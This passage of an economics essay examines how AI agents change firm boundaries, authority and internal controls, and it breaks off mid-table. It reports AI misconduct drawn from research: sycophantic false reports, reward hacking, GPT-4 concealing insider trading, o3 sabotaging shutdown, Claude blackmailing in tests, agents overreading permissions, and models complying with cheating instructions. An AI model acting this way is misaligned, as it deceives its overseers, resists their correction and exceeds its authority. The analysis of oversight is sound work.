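In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well, because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people and much of it could not be passed on to them. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a mathematical model of ownership to examine what happens to this argument if AI can collect and use such knowledge.

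The model builds on the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed. Contracts don't cover every situation, and the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in the situations they leave out. Ownership also strengthens a person's bargaining position, because she can keep using the asset if the partnership ends. Ownership therefore affects how much effort she puts into things that no contract can specify.

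One of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. In the simplest version there are two cafés, and each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes. The model asks whether headquarters or the managers should own the cafés. Two numbers largely determine the answer:

- The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. If λ is 2, coordination doubles its value.
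- Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of that effort's value that a manager with her own café could obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, she could obtain a fifth.

The parties divide what they earn by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add across every order in which they could join. The managers cannot make a deal without headquarters. For extra effort, a manager therefore gets a third of what the effort is worth when all three parties cooperate, plus a sixth of what it is worth when she and headquarters work without the other manager, plus half of what it is worth when she works alone.

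The part for full cooperation is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. Let the effort be worth 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets λ/6 from the partnership and nothing from working alone, since she has no café. If the managers own the cafés, she gets 1/6 from the partnership and α/2 from working alone. Multiplying everything by six shows that central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when:

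*λ > 1 + 3α*

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever the condition holds. Central ownership may still be better when the condition fails, for example if headquarters' own investments matter a great deal.

If λ = 2 and α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so headquarters should own the cafés. The manager's reward, excluding its constant part, is 0.33 under central ownership and 0.27 under local ownership.

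The result reverses if local knowledge cannot be transferred. Even if headquarters owns the second café, the café is useless to it without what its manager knows. A manager who bargains with headquarters alone therefore gains nothing from the second café, and her reward under central ownership falls from 2/6 to 1/6. Headquarters' incentive is now the same under both arrangements, so the managers should own the cafés.

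| Manager's reward for effort (λ = 2, α = 0.2) | Local knowledge can be transferred | Local knowledge cannot be transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters owns the cafés | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| The managers own the cafés | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is moving the economy from the right-hand column to the left. As long as only a plant's accounts clerk knows how its suppliers bill, the plant needs her or someone like her. Once the firm has written that knowledge into an AI agent's instructions, head office can process every plant's invoices.

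Central ownership also depends on how much of this information headquarters can handle. If it can handle only *K* of *N* cafés at once, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 20 cafés and the same values of λ and α, headquarters must be able to handle at least 13. AI makes central ownership more attractive by raising *K*, even if nothing else changes.

In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise firms but argues that it could equally decentralise them. Headquarters has unwritten knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains, while much of what a franchised café does is already in a manual. If AI can pass on headquarters' knowledge, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread to small businesses as well as large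 ones, as personal computers and mobile phones did.

Goldfarb is describing a rise in the model's α. If α doubles to 0.4, the threshold rises to 2.2, which a multiplier of 2 no longer reaches. The manager's reward is then 0.37 if she owns the café and 0.33 if she does not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge can flow outwards, but they expect central ownership wherever coordination is valuable enough.

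The disagreement is therefore about how much coordination adds to what a well-equipped local business can do alone, which varies by task. Head office can notice that a supplier has sent the same invoice to two plants, which neither plant can see by itself. But a plant with its own AI agent could match an invoice to a local delivery just as well as head office could.

### Evidence from retailing and software

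Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The equivalent share across the private sector has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

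These cases show that better information can move decisions to the centre, but they are weaker evidence about AI agents. Industries also become concentrated for many other reasons, including mergers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. Goldfarb's evidence has similar limits. He cites a 2025 experiment by Dell'Acqua and co-authors in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. That suggests firms may need smaller teams, but the experiment did not test whether they buy more from outside. He also points to small sellers on Amazon and Shopify, who run their own businesses but rely on a very large company for payments and logistics.

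The two sides may also be measuring different things. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow mainly in sales rather than staff. A company could therefore gain market share while employing fewer people, and both sides could claim to have predicted it.

AI may lead firms to bring some business software work in-house. Coding agents make it cheaper for a company to build its own programs instead of renting them. In the first quarter of 2026, an index of American software companies' shares fell by about 25% as investors worried about this. Klotz considers the fear overstated, because writing a program usually accounts for less than half of its lifetime cost, with the rest going to running, maintaining and adapting it. He expects firms to build both simple utilities and programs that set them apart from competitors, but to keep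 buying regulated and critical systems.

By this reasoning, a manufacturer might write its own tool for reading invoices and buy the software for its ledger. Klein and Wieczorek's argument leads to almost the opposite arrangement, in which outside AI agents read the invoices and the firm keeps control of the ledger. The two are compatible, because a firm can rent its accounting software and still have to answer for every entry in it.

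### When the work moves and the responsibility stays

Hydari and Muzaffar build their theory on this difference. They agree that AI agents make it cheaper to assemble a piece of work from parts that several companies supply. In their account, another company can carry out the work while the accountability boundary stays where it was.

A draft tax return is useful as a draft, but the firm can file it only if somebody can show where the figures came from and stand behind them. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "accountability assets" for things that make this possible, such as evidence logs, review procedures, official records and the right to sign off. Their value comes from making an AI system's output "legitimate, auditable, reviewable, and assignable to a responsible party after the fact".

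Whether the boundary moves depends on verification cost and on what they call responsibility transferability. This is the degree to which an organisation can shift responsibility for an output to another organisation, whether by contract, under professional rules or in daily operations. Warranties, insurance and independent certification increase it. Professional duties that attach to a particular person reduce it. The theory predicts three strategies:

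| Strategy | When to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Checking is cheap and responsibility can move | Extracting data from documents |
| Integrated | Checking is expensive or responsibility cannot move | Signing off an audit |
| Dual-track | A service combines both kinds of work | Drafting and then filing a legal document |

Document extraction means turning an invoice or a form into structured data. A customer can compare the data with the original or check a sample, and the supplier can promise a certain accuracy and redo faulty work. Any software can therefore use it as a component. The supplier's main worry is that many competitors can offer the same service.

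In an audit, an AI agent can find invoices, compare them with contracts, flag anomalies and draft the working papers. But the auditor's signed conclusion has value only if it rests on good evidence and sound judgements about which errors are large enough to matter, and professional standards require a record of both. "Integrated" here means that whoever signs also controls the evidence and the review, even if some of the computing happens elsewhere. The company being audited still hires an outside auditor to get an independent opinion.

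Legal work combines components a firm can buy with responsibility that stays inside it. A law firm can buy a service that drafts clauses or compares documents because a lawyer checks the result before anyone relies on it. If she has to repeat the research before she can trust a draft, buying it saves her little work. She also remains responsible for any brief she files in court, even if she has confirmed every citation. Drafting therefore fits the theory awkwardly, since components are supposed to be work for which responsibility can move, and the drafting service takes over none of the lawyer's responsibility.

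Procurement is the closest example to invoice processing. An outside service can score a supplier's financial and legal risks, but named people in the firm still decide whether to approve the supplier. Hydari and Muzaffar cite a Walmart system that negotiates with suppliers automatically, while the company sets the limits, decides which cases go to a person and controls approval. A pump manufacturer could similarly pay an outside service to read and match invoices and still approve the payments itself. If the service reads a delivery of 36 housings as 40, the contract may oblige it to compensate the manufacturer, but the manufacturer still has to correct its own books.

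Hydari and Muzaffar present a theory illustrated with cases, and they state that nobody has yet tested their propositions. They chose and rated the cases themselves. Muzaffar works at a company, Ensi.ai. In the clearest cases, audits and court filings, professional rules already fix who is responsible, so it is unsurprising that responsibility does not shift. Internal work without such rules, such as a sales forecast for the board, would be a harder test.

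The boundary can also move over time. Robo-advisers, programs that manage people's investments, spread in the United States under the existing rules for registered investment advisers, and in 2017 regulators' staff explained what they expected of them. Certification and insurance could similarly move the boundary for other work. Hydari and Muzaffar expect that after a serious failure customers will demand more evidence, review and sign-off, even if they continue to use outside software. A firm that sends work out without keeping these checks can also lose track of its own decision rules, a problem they call rule debt.

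In a related prediction, Klein and Wieczorek expect many mid-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques", which sell accountability for results that AI agents produce. They reason from the cost of a task, which includes computing and the expected loss from errors. Computing may become very cheap, but a wrong payment of $100,000 would be as expensive as before. A trust boutique would need far fewer employees than a firm that did the work itself, but it would be just as responsible for the results.

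### Dependence on a rented model

A manufacturer that approves its own payments probably still rents a supplier's model to prepare them. The supplier could raise the price, change the terms or replace the model with one that behaves differently. Williamson's theory suggests asking how much of the manufacturer's investment would lose its value if it switched suppliers.

Klotz thinks that dependence on an AI supplier is generally less binding than dependence on a traditional software company. Several suppliers offer comparable models, and a firm that has built its own programs can take the code with it. He reached this conclusion by reasoning about software development, not by measuring what it costs firms to switch. It is plausible for the model itself, which resembles Williamson's standard goods. What the firm has built around the model varies more:

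| What the firm has built | Value with a new supplier |
|---|---|
| Notes on how each supplier bills | Nearly all of it |
| Connection to the accounting system | Most of it, if both suppliers use the same protocol |
| Instructions adapted to one model's quirks | Little |
| Test results for each kind of invoice | Almost none |

In an invented example, a firm pays its AI supplier 30 cents for each of 50,000 invoices a year, or $15,000. Before switching to a new model, it would test the model on 300 invoices of each of the ten kinds it handles. At $2 per check, the tests cost $6,000, and adapting the instructions costs another $5,000. If the current supplier doubles its price and a rival charges the old one, the firm recovers the $11,000 in about nine months. If the supplier raises its price by only 20%, recovering that money takes almost four years, and the firm would probably accept the increase.

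The supplier therefore has some of the power that the foundry gained from its moulds, but the sums are small. If a supplier charges all its customers the same list price, exploiting those who are locked in would also put off new ones. The sums are larger in work that uses a lot of AI. Someone who uses as much as OpenAI's median researcher would spend about $600,000 a year at list prices, so a 20% price increase would cost another $120,000 a year.

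A change in the model's behaviour can be expensive even if the price stays the same. Klotz notes that AI systems can give different outputs for identical inputs and that their capabilities often shift every quarter. When the supplier replaces the model, the old test results no longer show how well the AI agent handles foreign-currency invoices. The firm in the example then has to spend $6,000 on new tests, even though it hasn't switched suppliers. But the replacement also makes switching cheaper, because the firm must test a new model anyway and choosing a rival's adds only the $5,000 for new instructions.

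The terms matter partly because of what the supplier can see. Klotz points out that an AI supplier may learn a firm's business logic as well as its data, because the model takes part in the work. For invoices, that could include the limits below which nobody reviews a payment and the prices the manufacturer pays each foundry. If the supplier later loosens its rules on using this information, the manufacturer can leave, but the supplier will still know what it has already learned.

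Companies that sell specialised tools through someone else's AI agent are more exposed than the companies that use those tools. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that the agent's operator sees what users ask for, which tools they try and which results satisfy them. The operator can use this knowledge to favour other tools or build its own. A company that sells invoice-reading software this way could lose its customers to the operator, while the manufacturer that uses the software would mainly lose some choice.

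Williamson's remedy for strong dependence is to own both stages. Here that would mean training a model, which few firms could afford. A cheaper option is an open-weight model, which a firm can download, modify and run on its own computers. The developer cannot then change the firm's copy or raise its price. Klotz warns that such models lag behind the best commercial ones and get improvements later. This may matter much more for writing software than for matching invoices.

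The records may be the hardest thing to replace. If the only log of who approved each payment, and on what evidence, is on the AI supplier's platform, the manufacturer has to answer for decisions while another company holds the evidence for them. Hydari and Muzaffar warn sellers of specialised software about the same danger. If the manufacturer copies each approval and its evidence into its own accounting system, it can change models without losing the records. Otherwise it may have to keep paying the old supplier for as long as its auditors might ask to see the log.

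## How authority over an AI agent differs from authority over an employee

Even if the pump manufacturer keeps control of both invoice approval and the records, its managers still need someone or something to prepare the payments the way they want. With a clerk, they rely on authority, which means they give instructions and she mostly follows them. Economists have explained in some detail why she does so and when she won't, but only part of that explanation applies to an AI agent.

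### Orders within a range

In Coase's account, an employee follows orders within the limits that her contract sets. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) presents a mathematical model that compares this arrangement with a sales contract, in which the two sides fix the task and the price in advance. Simon used the model to work out when both sides would rationally prefer employment, and how far the employer's authority would then extend.

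In an invented example, a manufacturer doesn't yet know whether it will need a clerk next month to match invoices or to count stock, and both are equally likely. The task it turns out to need will be worth $5,000 to it, and the other $3,000. The clerk would want $2,000 for matching invoices and $2,200 for counting stock. If they agree on invoices now, the firm gets work worth $4,000 on average and keeps $2,000 after paying her. If it pays a wage of $2,100 and picks the task later, it keeps $2,900.

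Now suppose she hates counting stock and would want $6,000 to do it. She would need a wage of $4,000 to compensate her for an even chance of either task, which leaves the firm only $1,000. The firm does better to leave counting stock out of the contract. Employment therefore suits work that the employer cannot specify in advance and that the worker doesn't much mind doing.

An AI agent has no known dislike of tasks such as counting stock, so the firm pays nothing extra for it to take on a wider range of duties. Its limits come from the developer, which trains the model to decline some requests, and the deployer, which decides which systems the agent can reach. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that a relationship between principal and agent normally requires both to agree to it, which current AI agents cannot genuinely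 do. This matters in practice because a clerk who has agreed to a range of duties knows roughly where it ends and is likely to speak up when an order falls outside it. Control over system access is a cruder limit, because an agent that can reach the payment system can make improper payments as well as proper ones.

### Fiat and forbearance

Economists call the power to settle a matter by giving an order "fiat". Williamson argued in 1991, and again in his Nobel lecture, that fiat works inside firms partly because courts leave internal disputes to the firm. A manufacturer can sue a foundry for delivering late, but the manufacturer's accounts department cannot sue its warehouse over late receipts. Williamson called this legal regime forbearance and described the firm as "its own final court of ultimate appeal". Forbearance covers only internal business decisions, so an employee can still sue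 over unpaid wages, and a supplier over an unpaid bill.

In Williamson's scheme, market and hierarchy differ in three respects: the strength of incentives, the amount of administrative control and the kind of contract law. An independent foundry has strong incentives because it keeps whatever it saves, but the manufacturer it supplies cannot direct the foundry's staff, and a court settles serious disputes between the two firms. If the manufacturer owns the foundry, incentives are weaker, but the manufacturer can direct the staff and settle disputes internally. Each of the three attributes could be strong or weak, giving eight combinations, but Williamson thought that only these two were internally consistent at the extremes.

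The combinations suit different kinds of change. Hayek admired how firms in a market adjust separately to a new price without anyone directing them. The management theorist Chester Barnard was more interested in changes that people have to make together and on purpose, which is what managers are for. Williamson's scheme gives the first kind to markets and the second to hierarchies. An AI agent doesn't fit either column neatly:

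| | Outside supplier | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Strong, since it keeps what it saves | Weak, since her salary changes little | None from pay; training shapes its goals beforehand |
| Managers' control | Weak | Strong, if she cooperates | Strong over access and instructions, weak over how it reaches decisions |
| Who settles disputes | Courts | Mostly managers | Managers, except for disputes with the developer |
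| Separate adjustment | Good | Moderate | Fast where instructions cover the change |
| Joint adjustment | Poor | Good | Very fast, since all copies can get the same instruction |

The AI agent has the clearest advantage in joint adjustment. If the manufacturer falls out with a foundry, one new instruction can stop payments to it at every plant within five minutes. The same instruction would take longer to reach a dozen clerks in four towns, since at least one of them is likely to be on holiday.

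The manufacturer has authority over the agent's work but not over the model itself, which it gets through a market contract. A firm that trains its own clerks has authority over both their training and their work. If an update makes the agent worse at reading handwritten delivery notes, the finance director can order her staff to check those notes, but she cannot order the developer to bring the old model back. She can complain, switch suppliers or sue.

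### AI agents that do not shirk

Despite their doubts about controlling AI agents, Hadfield and Koh note that agents designed not to shirk would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. The argument depends on three premises: that AI agents don't mind working, that developers can give them the goals their users want, and that an agent with those goals needs no supervision.

AI agents probably don't mind working. An AI agent has no reason to slow down on the thousandth invoice or when the manager goes home, but it can still produce work that looks like shirking. Gabison and Xian describe sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to give an answer that the person judging it would like instead of a better one. A finance director who wants to close the books by Friday may receive a report that all the invoices match when some don't.

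Giving an AI agent the right goals is much harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, recall an OpenAI experiment in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling the targets and never finished the race. They conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Training can also have unintended effects. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and co-authors, who trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. The manufacturer also doesn't train the model it uses. The developer shaped the model's goals with all its customers in mind, and the manufacturer can only add instructions.

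Even an AI agent with exactly the right goals would need supervision, because supervision also catches honest mistakes, such as a devoted clerk misreading a decimal comma. But monitoring may be less useful with AI agents than with people. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with AI agents, which make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

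Speed matters because a manager can keep the right to decide without deciding anything. In a 1997 model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated formal authority, the right to choose, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. A manager who approves a list of 500 payments every Thursday has formal authority over all of them. If she knows nothing about 490 of them, the AI agent that drew up the list has in effect decided those. In the model, a boss sometimes gains by staying ignorant, because subordinates who expect her to overrule them stop gathering information. An AI agent that reads every document it receives gives her no obvious reason to stay ignorant.

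### What an instruction leaves out

The contracts Williamson describes have gaps because nobody can foresee everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers don't think of every case, and covering the cases they do think of takes time and money. Some things they want are too hard to describe or measure. They may also deliberately leave a question open because they expect to know more later. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

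The manufacturer might tell its AI agent to pay every invoice that matches its order and receipt by the due date. That instruction doesn't cover what to do if the foundry has sent the same invoice twice under two numbers, changed its bank account yesterday, or become insolvent while it still owes the manufacturer a refund. An experienced clerk given the same instruction would stop and ask in all three cases.

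Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference with an example from a 2016 paper by Amodei and co-authors. A robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she knows that the contract includes implied terms from law and custom. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose her job, and she may feel ashamed.

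A general rule against side effects would not solve the problem. If a worker is carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients and a vase blocks the only quick route, she should knock it over. If the patients regard the vase as sacred, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that a list of values will never be complete either. They propose that researchers build AI that can work out, as the worker does, what the surrounding community would read into an agreement.

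The vase example is dated, because models trained on vast amounts of human writing have since absorbed a good deal of common sense, and a current model would probably know about vases. But it cannot have learned a custom that exists only in one accounts department and that nobody has written down. Even when a model knows a norm, it may not follow it if an instruction conflicts with it. Gabison and Xian give the example of confidential information, which a person may recognise as too sensitive to pass on, while an AI agent may need to be told. The manufacturer's agent, disputing a price with one foundry, might attach a rival foundry's quote as evidence.

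An AI agent can also treat a gap in its instructions as permission to act. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them broader permission than anyone had intended.

The obvious remedy is to have the agent ask when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that, in more advanced systems, willingness to ask might show how well a system's goals match its user's, since a badly matched system would lose more by being overruled. They add that counting the questions would not be enough, because a system could ask only where the answer makes little difference to it. For example, an AI agent could score well on such a count by asking about every three-cent rounding error, even if it never asked about a new bank account.

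### Opportunism without a salary

Williamson assumed opportunism, or self-interest with guile, while Herbert Simon preferred the term "frailty of motive". In the lecture, Williamson agreed that most people do what they say, and some do more, without calculating whether they will benefit. He was interested in the exceptions, when something unforeseen happens and a great deal is at stake.

Much of an employee's self-interest has no counterpart in an AI agent, which doesn't want a holiday or a gift from a supplier. It also doesn't bargain as an employee can. The only clerk who understands how the suppliers bill can ask for a rise because the firm would struggle without her. If the firm depends on an AI agent instead, only the agent's developer can take advantage of that dependence in this way.

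Goals can conflict with an AI agent too, even if the agent wants nothing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if its stated reward differs from what people value. Such a system earns its reward even where doing so makes people worse off, as the boat did. AI agents can also act with guile. GPT-4 hid its insider trading in the simulated company, although it had no money of its own to gain.

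In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also considered "strongly strategic" systems, which would resist being switched off or given new goals, but called them speculative. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh cited tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and in which Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These results came from tests rather than from work inside firms, but they bear on whether a firm's authority over an AI agent is as complete as it looks.

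Williamson's remaining assumption was that it is hard to tell in advance who will cheat. This is easier with AI agents in one way, because a firm can learn something about every copy of an agent by testing one, which it cannot do with clerks. But Gabison and Xian note that AI agents can behave differently when the same request is worded differently, so the results may not hold for wordings the firm did not test.

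### Pay, careers, reputation and punishment

Pay is the most familiar way for employers to keep employees' goals close to their own, but most firms use it cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, will focus on test practice at the expense of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, mechanics who earn more for each repair have a reason to recommend unnecessary ones.

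The score an AI agent receives in training is its nearest equivalent to pay, and the same lesson applies to it. An agent rewarded in training for the number of invoices it clears may clear some that it should have queried. If the developer cannot measure good judgement about exceptions, it may have to weaken the reward for speed. The manufacturer has no wage to adjust, so it has to change the instructions if it wants to change the agent's aims. Gabison and Xian add that anyone who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must first understand what "motivates" it, or assume that it responds to the same things as people.

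Careers let an employer reward conduct that it cannot measure month by month. A clerk who hopes to run the department in ten years will take care even with invoices that nobody is likely to check. A firm can also give an AI agent more authority over time, for example by letting it pay bills up to $500 at first and up to $5,000 after a good year. This helps the firm because it has learned how the agent performs, but there is no reason to think that the prospect of a higher limit made the agent more careful.

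An employee's reputation follows her to her next job, so she has something to lose even if she plans to leave. For AI agents, Hadfield and Koh discuss records of past behaviour that future trading partners could consult. They warn that agents might be able to erase or falsify these records, and they ask whether one violation, perhaps accidental, should blacklist an agent permanently. Such records could help firms choose between agents, but they would mainly give an incentive to the developer, which loses customers if its product gets a bad reputation.

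Punishment is the means that economists have connected most directly with authority. Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik (2006), in *Disobedience and Authority*, start from the observation that a manager can give an order and still not get it carried out. A dean can set standards for teaching, but professors with tenure can follow them half-heartedly. In their basic model, the manager's only weapon is dismissal. A worker who disobeys an order gets her own way now. If the firm dismisses her for it, she loses the chance to get her own way next time and has to look for another job. She therefore obeys if:

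*δ × (b + s) ≥ b*

Here *b* is what getting her own way is worth to her each time, *s* is what it costs her to find a new job, and δ (delta) is the weight she gives to the future. Suppose *b* is $500 and δ is 0.9. If finding a job costs her $1,000, disobeying would gain her $500 now but lose her $1,350 later, so she obeys. If finding a job costs her nothing, she would lose only $450 later, so she disobeys.

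The threat of dismissal must also be believable. If a replacement would be worth $6,000 to the firm but cost $8,000 to find and train, the firm won't dismiss the worker, and she knows it. The manager may as well let her decide. Marino and colleagues found support for this in US National Organizations Survey data from 1996–97 and 2002. Workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and where they had good opportunities elsewhere.

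As far as anyone knows, an AI agent gains nothing from disobedience and loses nothing from dismissal, so both *b* and *s* are zero. This is usually convenient, because training disposes the agent to follow instructions without a threat. But if training has left a tendency that conflicts with an order, a threat won't correct it. The tests that Hadfield and Koh cite suggest that the prospect of shutdown could even prompt resistance. Deleting the copy that made a mistake doesn't help either, because the other copies would make the same mistake. The firm would have to change the instructions or replace the model.

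Marino and colleagues conclude that where managers cannot enforce their orders, they should hire people whose preferences already fit the firm's, and that raw ability matters relatively more in jobs where workers do as they are told. By the same reasoning, a firm that lets an AI agent decide about exceptions should select it for its conduct in tests as well as its accuracy. The firm can also block an agent's action altogether, for example by preventing it from paying a new bank account. Their model assumes that managers lack this power over human workers, as when a manager cannot stop a salesman from being unenthusiastic about a product.

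### What delegation does to the person in charge

Authority over a machine can change the behaviour of the person who gives the orders. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. Most used a standard honesty test in which participants saw a die roll in private and reported the number. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by reporting a 2 as a 6. Each participant reported ten rolls.

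In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. The first group reported die rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine report for them. The second group wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. The third chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine: one with only honest reports, one with occasional cheating, and one in which every report was a 6. The fourth set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

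| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train a machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal for a machine | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half of each group delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

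Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how wrong cheating feels. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to see herself telling a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine. The measure of honesty probably exaggerates the contrast a little, since moving the dial one notch is vaguer than writing a false number. But the definition alone can't explain a gap as large as 75% to 15%, and changing the labels on the dial made no real difference.

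In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage over rental pricing software advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". A finance director could do something similar without quite intending it. If she tells an AI agent to get the amount owed to suppliers as low as possible by the end of the year, the agent may start rejecting valid invoices over trivial discrepancies, which she would never have told a clerk to do.

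Firms mostly instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are less alarming. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. They classed about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, while outside raters put the figure at 40%. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. In a fourth study, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 83% of the income and people to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

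### Refusing an improper order

A manager who wants a clerk to backdate an invoice has to ask her, and she can refuse, object to someone more senior or resign. Any of these makes the scheme harder and riskier, because the manager must find another clerk and the first, who now knows about it, might report it. Simon's range of acceptable orders therefore protects the firm and outsiders as well as the worker. However, employees may also refuse legitimate orders, such as an instruction to use a new accounting system.

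Köbis and colleagues tested whether machines provide the same check. They recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions from the die-roll study and paid them more if they complied. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Almost all the people and machines given honest instructions followed them. When the instructions asked for full cheating, people complied in only about 25% to 40% of cases across the die-roll and tax studies. The machines complied in about 95% of die-roll cases and 60% of tax cases. The difference remained when people received instructions written for machines and machines received instructions written for people.

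Warnings reduced cheating somewhat. The researchers tested a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placing each either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The flat prohibition at the end of the request worked best, but it usually did not eliminate cheating. It is also the least practical, because a firm would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and ban it by name, which is again the problem of incomplete instructions. And if the prohibition is in the user's own request, a manager who wants an invoice backdated can leave it out.

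The compliance figures come from 2023 and 2024 models, and current ones may refuse more or less often. GPT-4 responded best to the warnings, although it was the oldest of the four models. The human figures may overstate how often employees would refuse improper orders. The participants were strangers who risked losing a small payment, while a clerk who refuses her manager may lose her job. In Marino and colleagues' model, the fear that makes her follow proper orders would also make her follow improper ones.

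Even so, needing more than one person to carry out a fraud can give a firm protection that the averages don't show. Suppose a fraud needs two clerks, each of whom would go along with it 40% of the time. If they decide independently, both agree only 16% of the time. Two copies of one AI agent are likely to give the same answer to the same request, so a second copy adds little protection.

An AI agent's refusals also depend on the developer, who decides what the model will decline, and the deployer, who decides which model to use. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. The participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

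## How internal controls change

Long before computers, accountants relied on the chance that a second clerk would refuse to join a fraud. Much of internal control still depends on people wanting to keep their jobs, noticing anything odd and working at a limited speed. Only some of these assumptions hold for AI agents, so a firm that uses agents to process its invoices has to review each control separately.

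### COSO's framework and section 404

Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) calls COSO's framework the one that companies most commonly use to evaluate their controls over financial reporting. The current version dates from 2013 and has five components. At the pump manufacturer they might look like this:

- **Control environment:** the board and the finance director make clear who may approve payments, and act when somebody ignores the rules.
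- **Risk assessment:** staff work out how payments could go wrong, for instance through forged invoices.
- **Control activities:** clerks match invoices, managers approve them, and somebody phones the supplier before the firm pays into a new bank account.
- **Information and communication:** warehouse receipts reach the accounts department in time, and employees know where to report a problem.
- **Monitoring:** internal auditors check later whether anyone really made the phone calls.

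The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. They cannot call the controls effective if they find a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor of a larger company to give its own opinion on the controls.

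In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed exempting more companies from the auditor's opinion on internal controls, which may make the opinion much rarer. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, wrote to the SEC that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC had analysed would not need the opinion, including some that are already exempt. Managers would still have to assess the controls themselves, but most listed companies would not need an outside auditor's opinion on whether the controls over an AI agent work.

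COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) keeps the five components of the organization's internal control framework and explicitly covers AI agents. It starts from the principle that a firm should treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. The guidance is voluntary and its case studies name no firms, so it shows what accountants recommend but not how well the recommendations work.

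Audit regulators have been less specific. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, recently amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis, but the amendments explicitly leave out AI, according to CalCPA, the Californian accountants' association. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, says that the PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, and that an audit team that gives a task to a tool remains responsible for that task.

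### The invoice process, control by control

| Control | What it assumes about people | Does this hold for an AI agent? | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The approver has something to lose and works at human speed | No | A named employee who answers for the agent, and limits on total payments |
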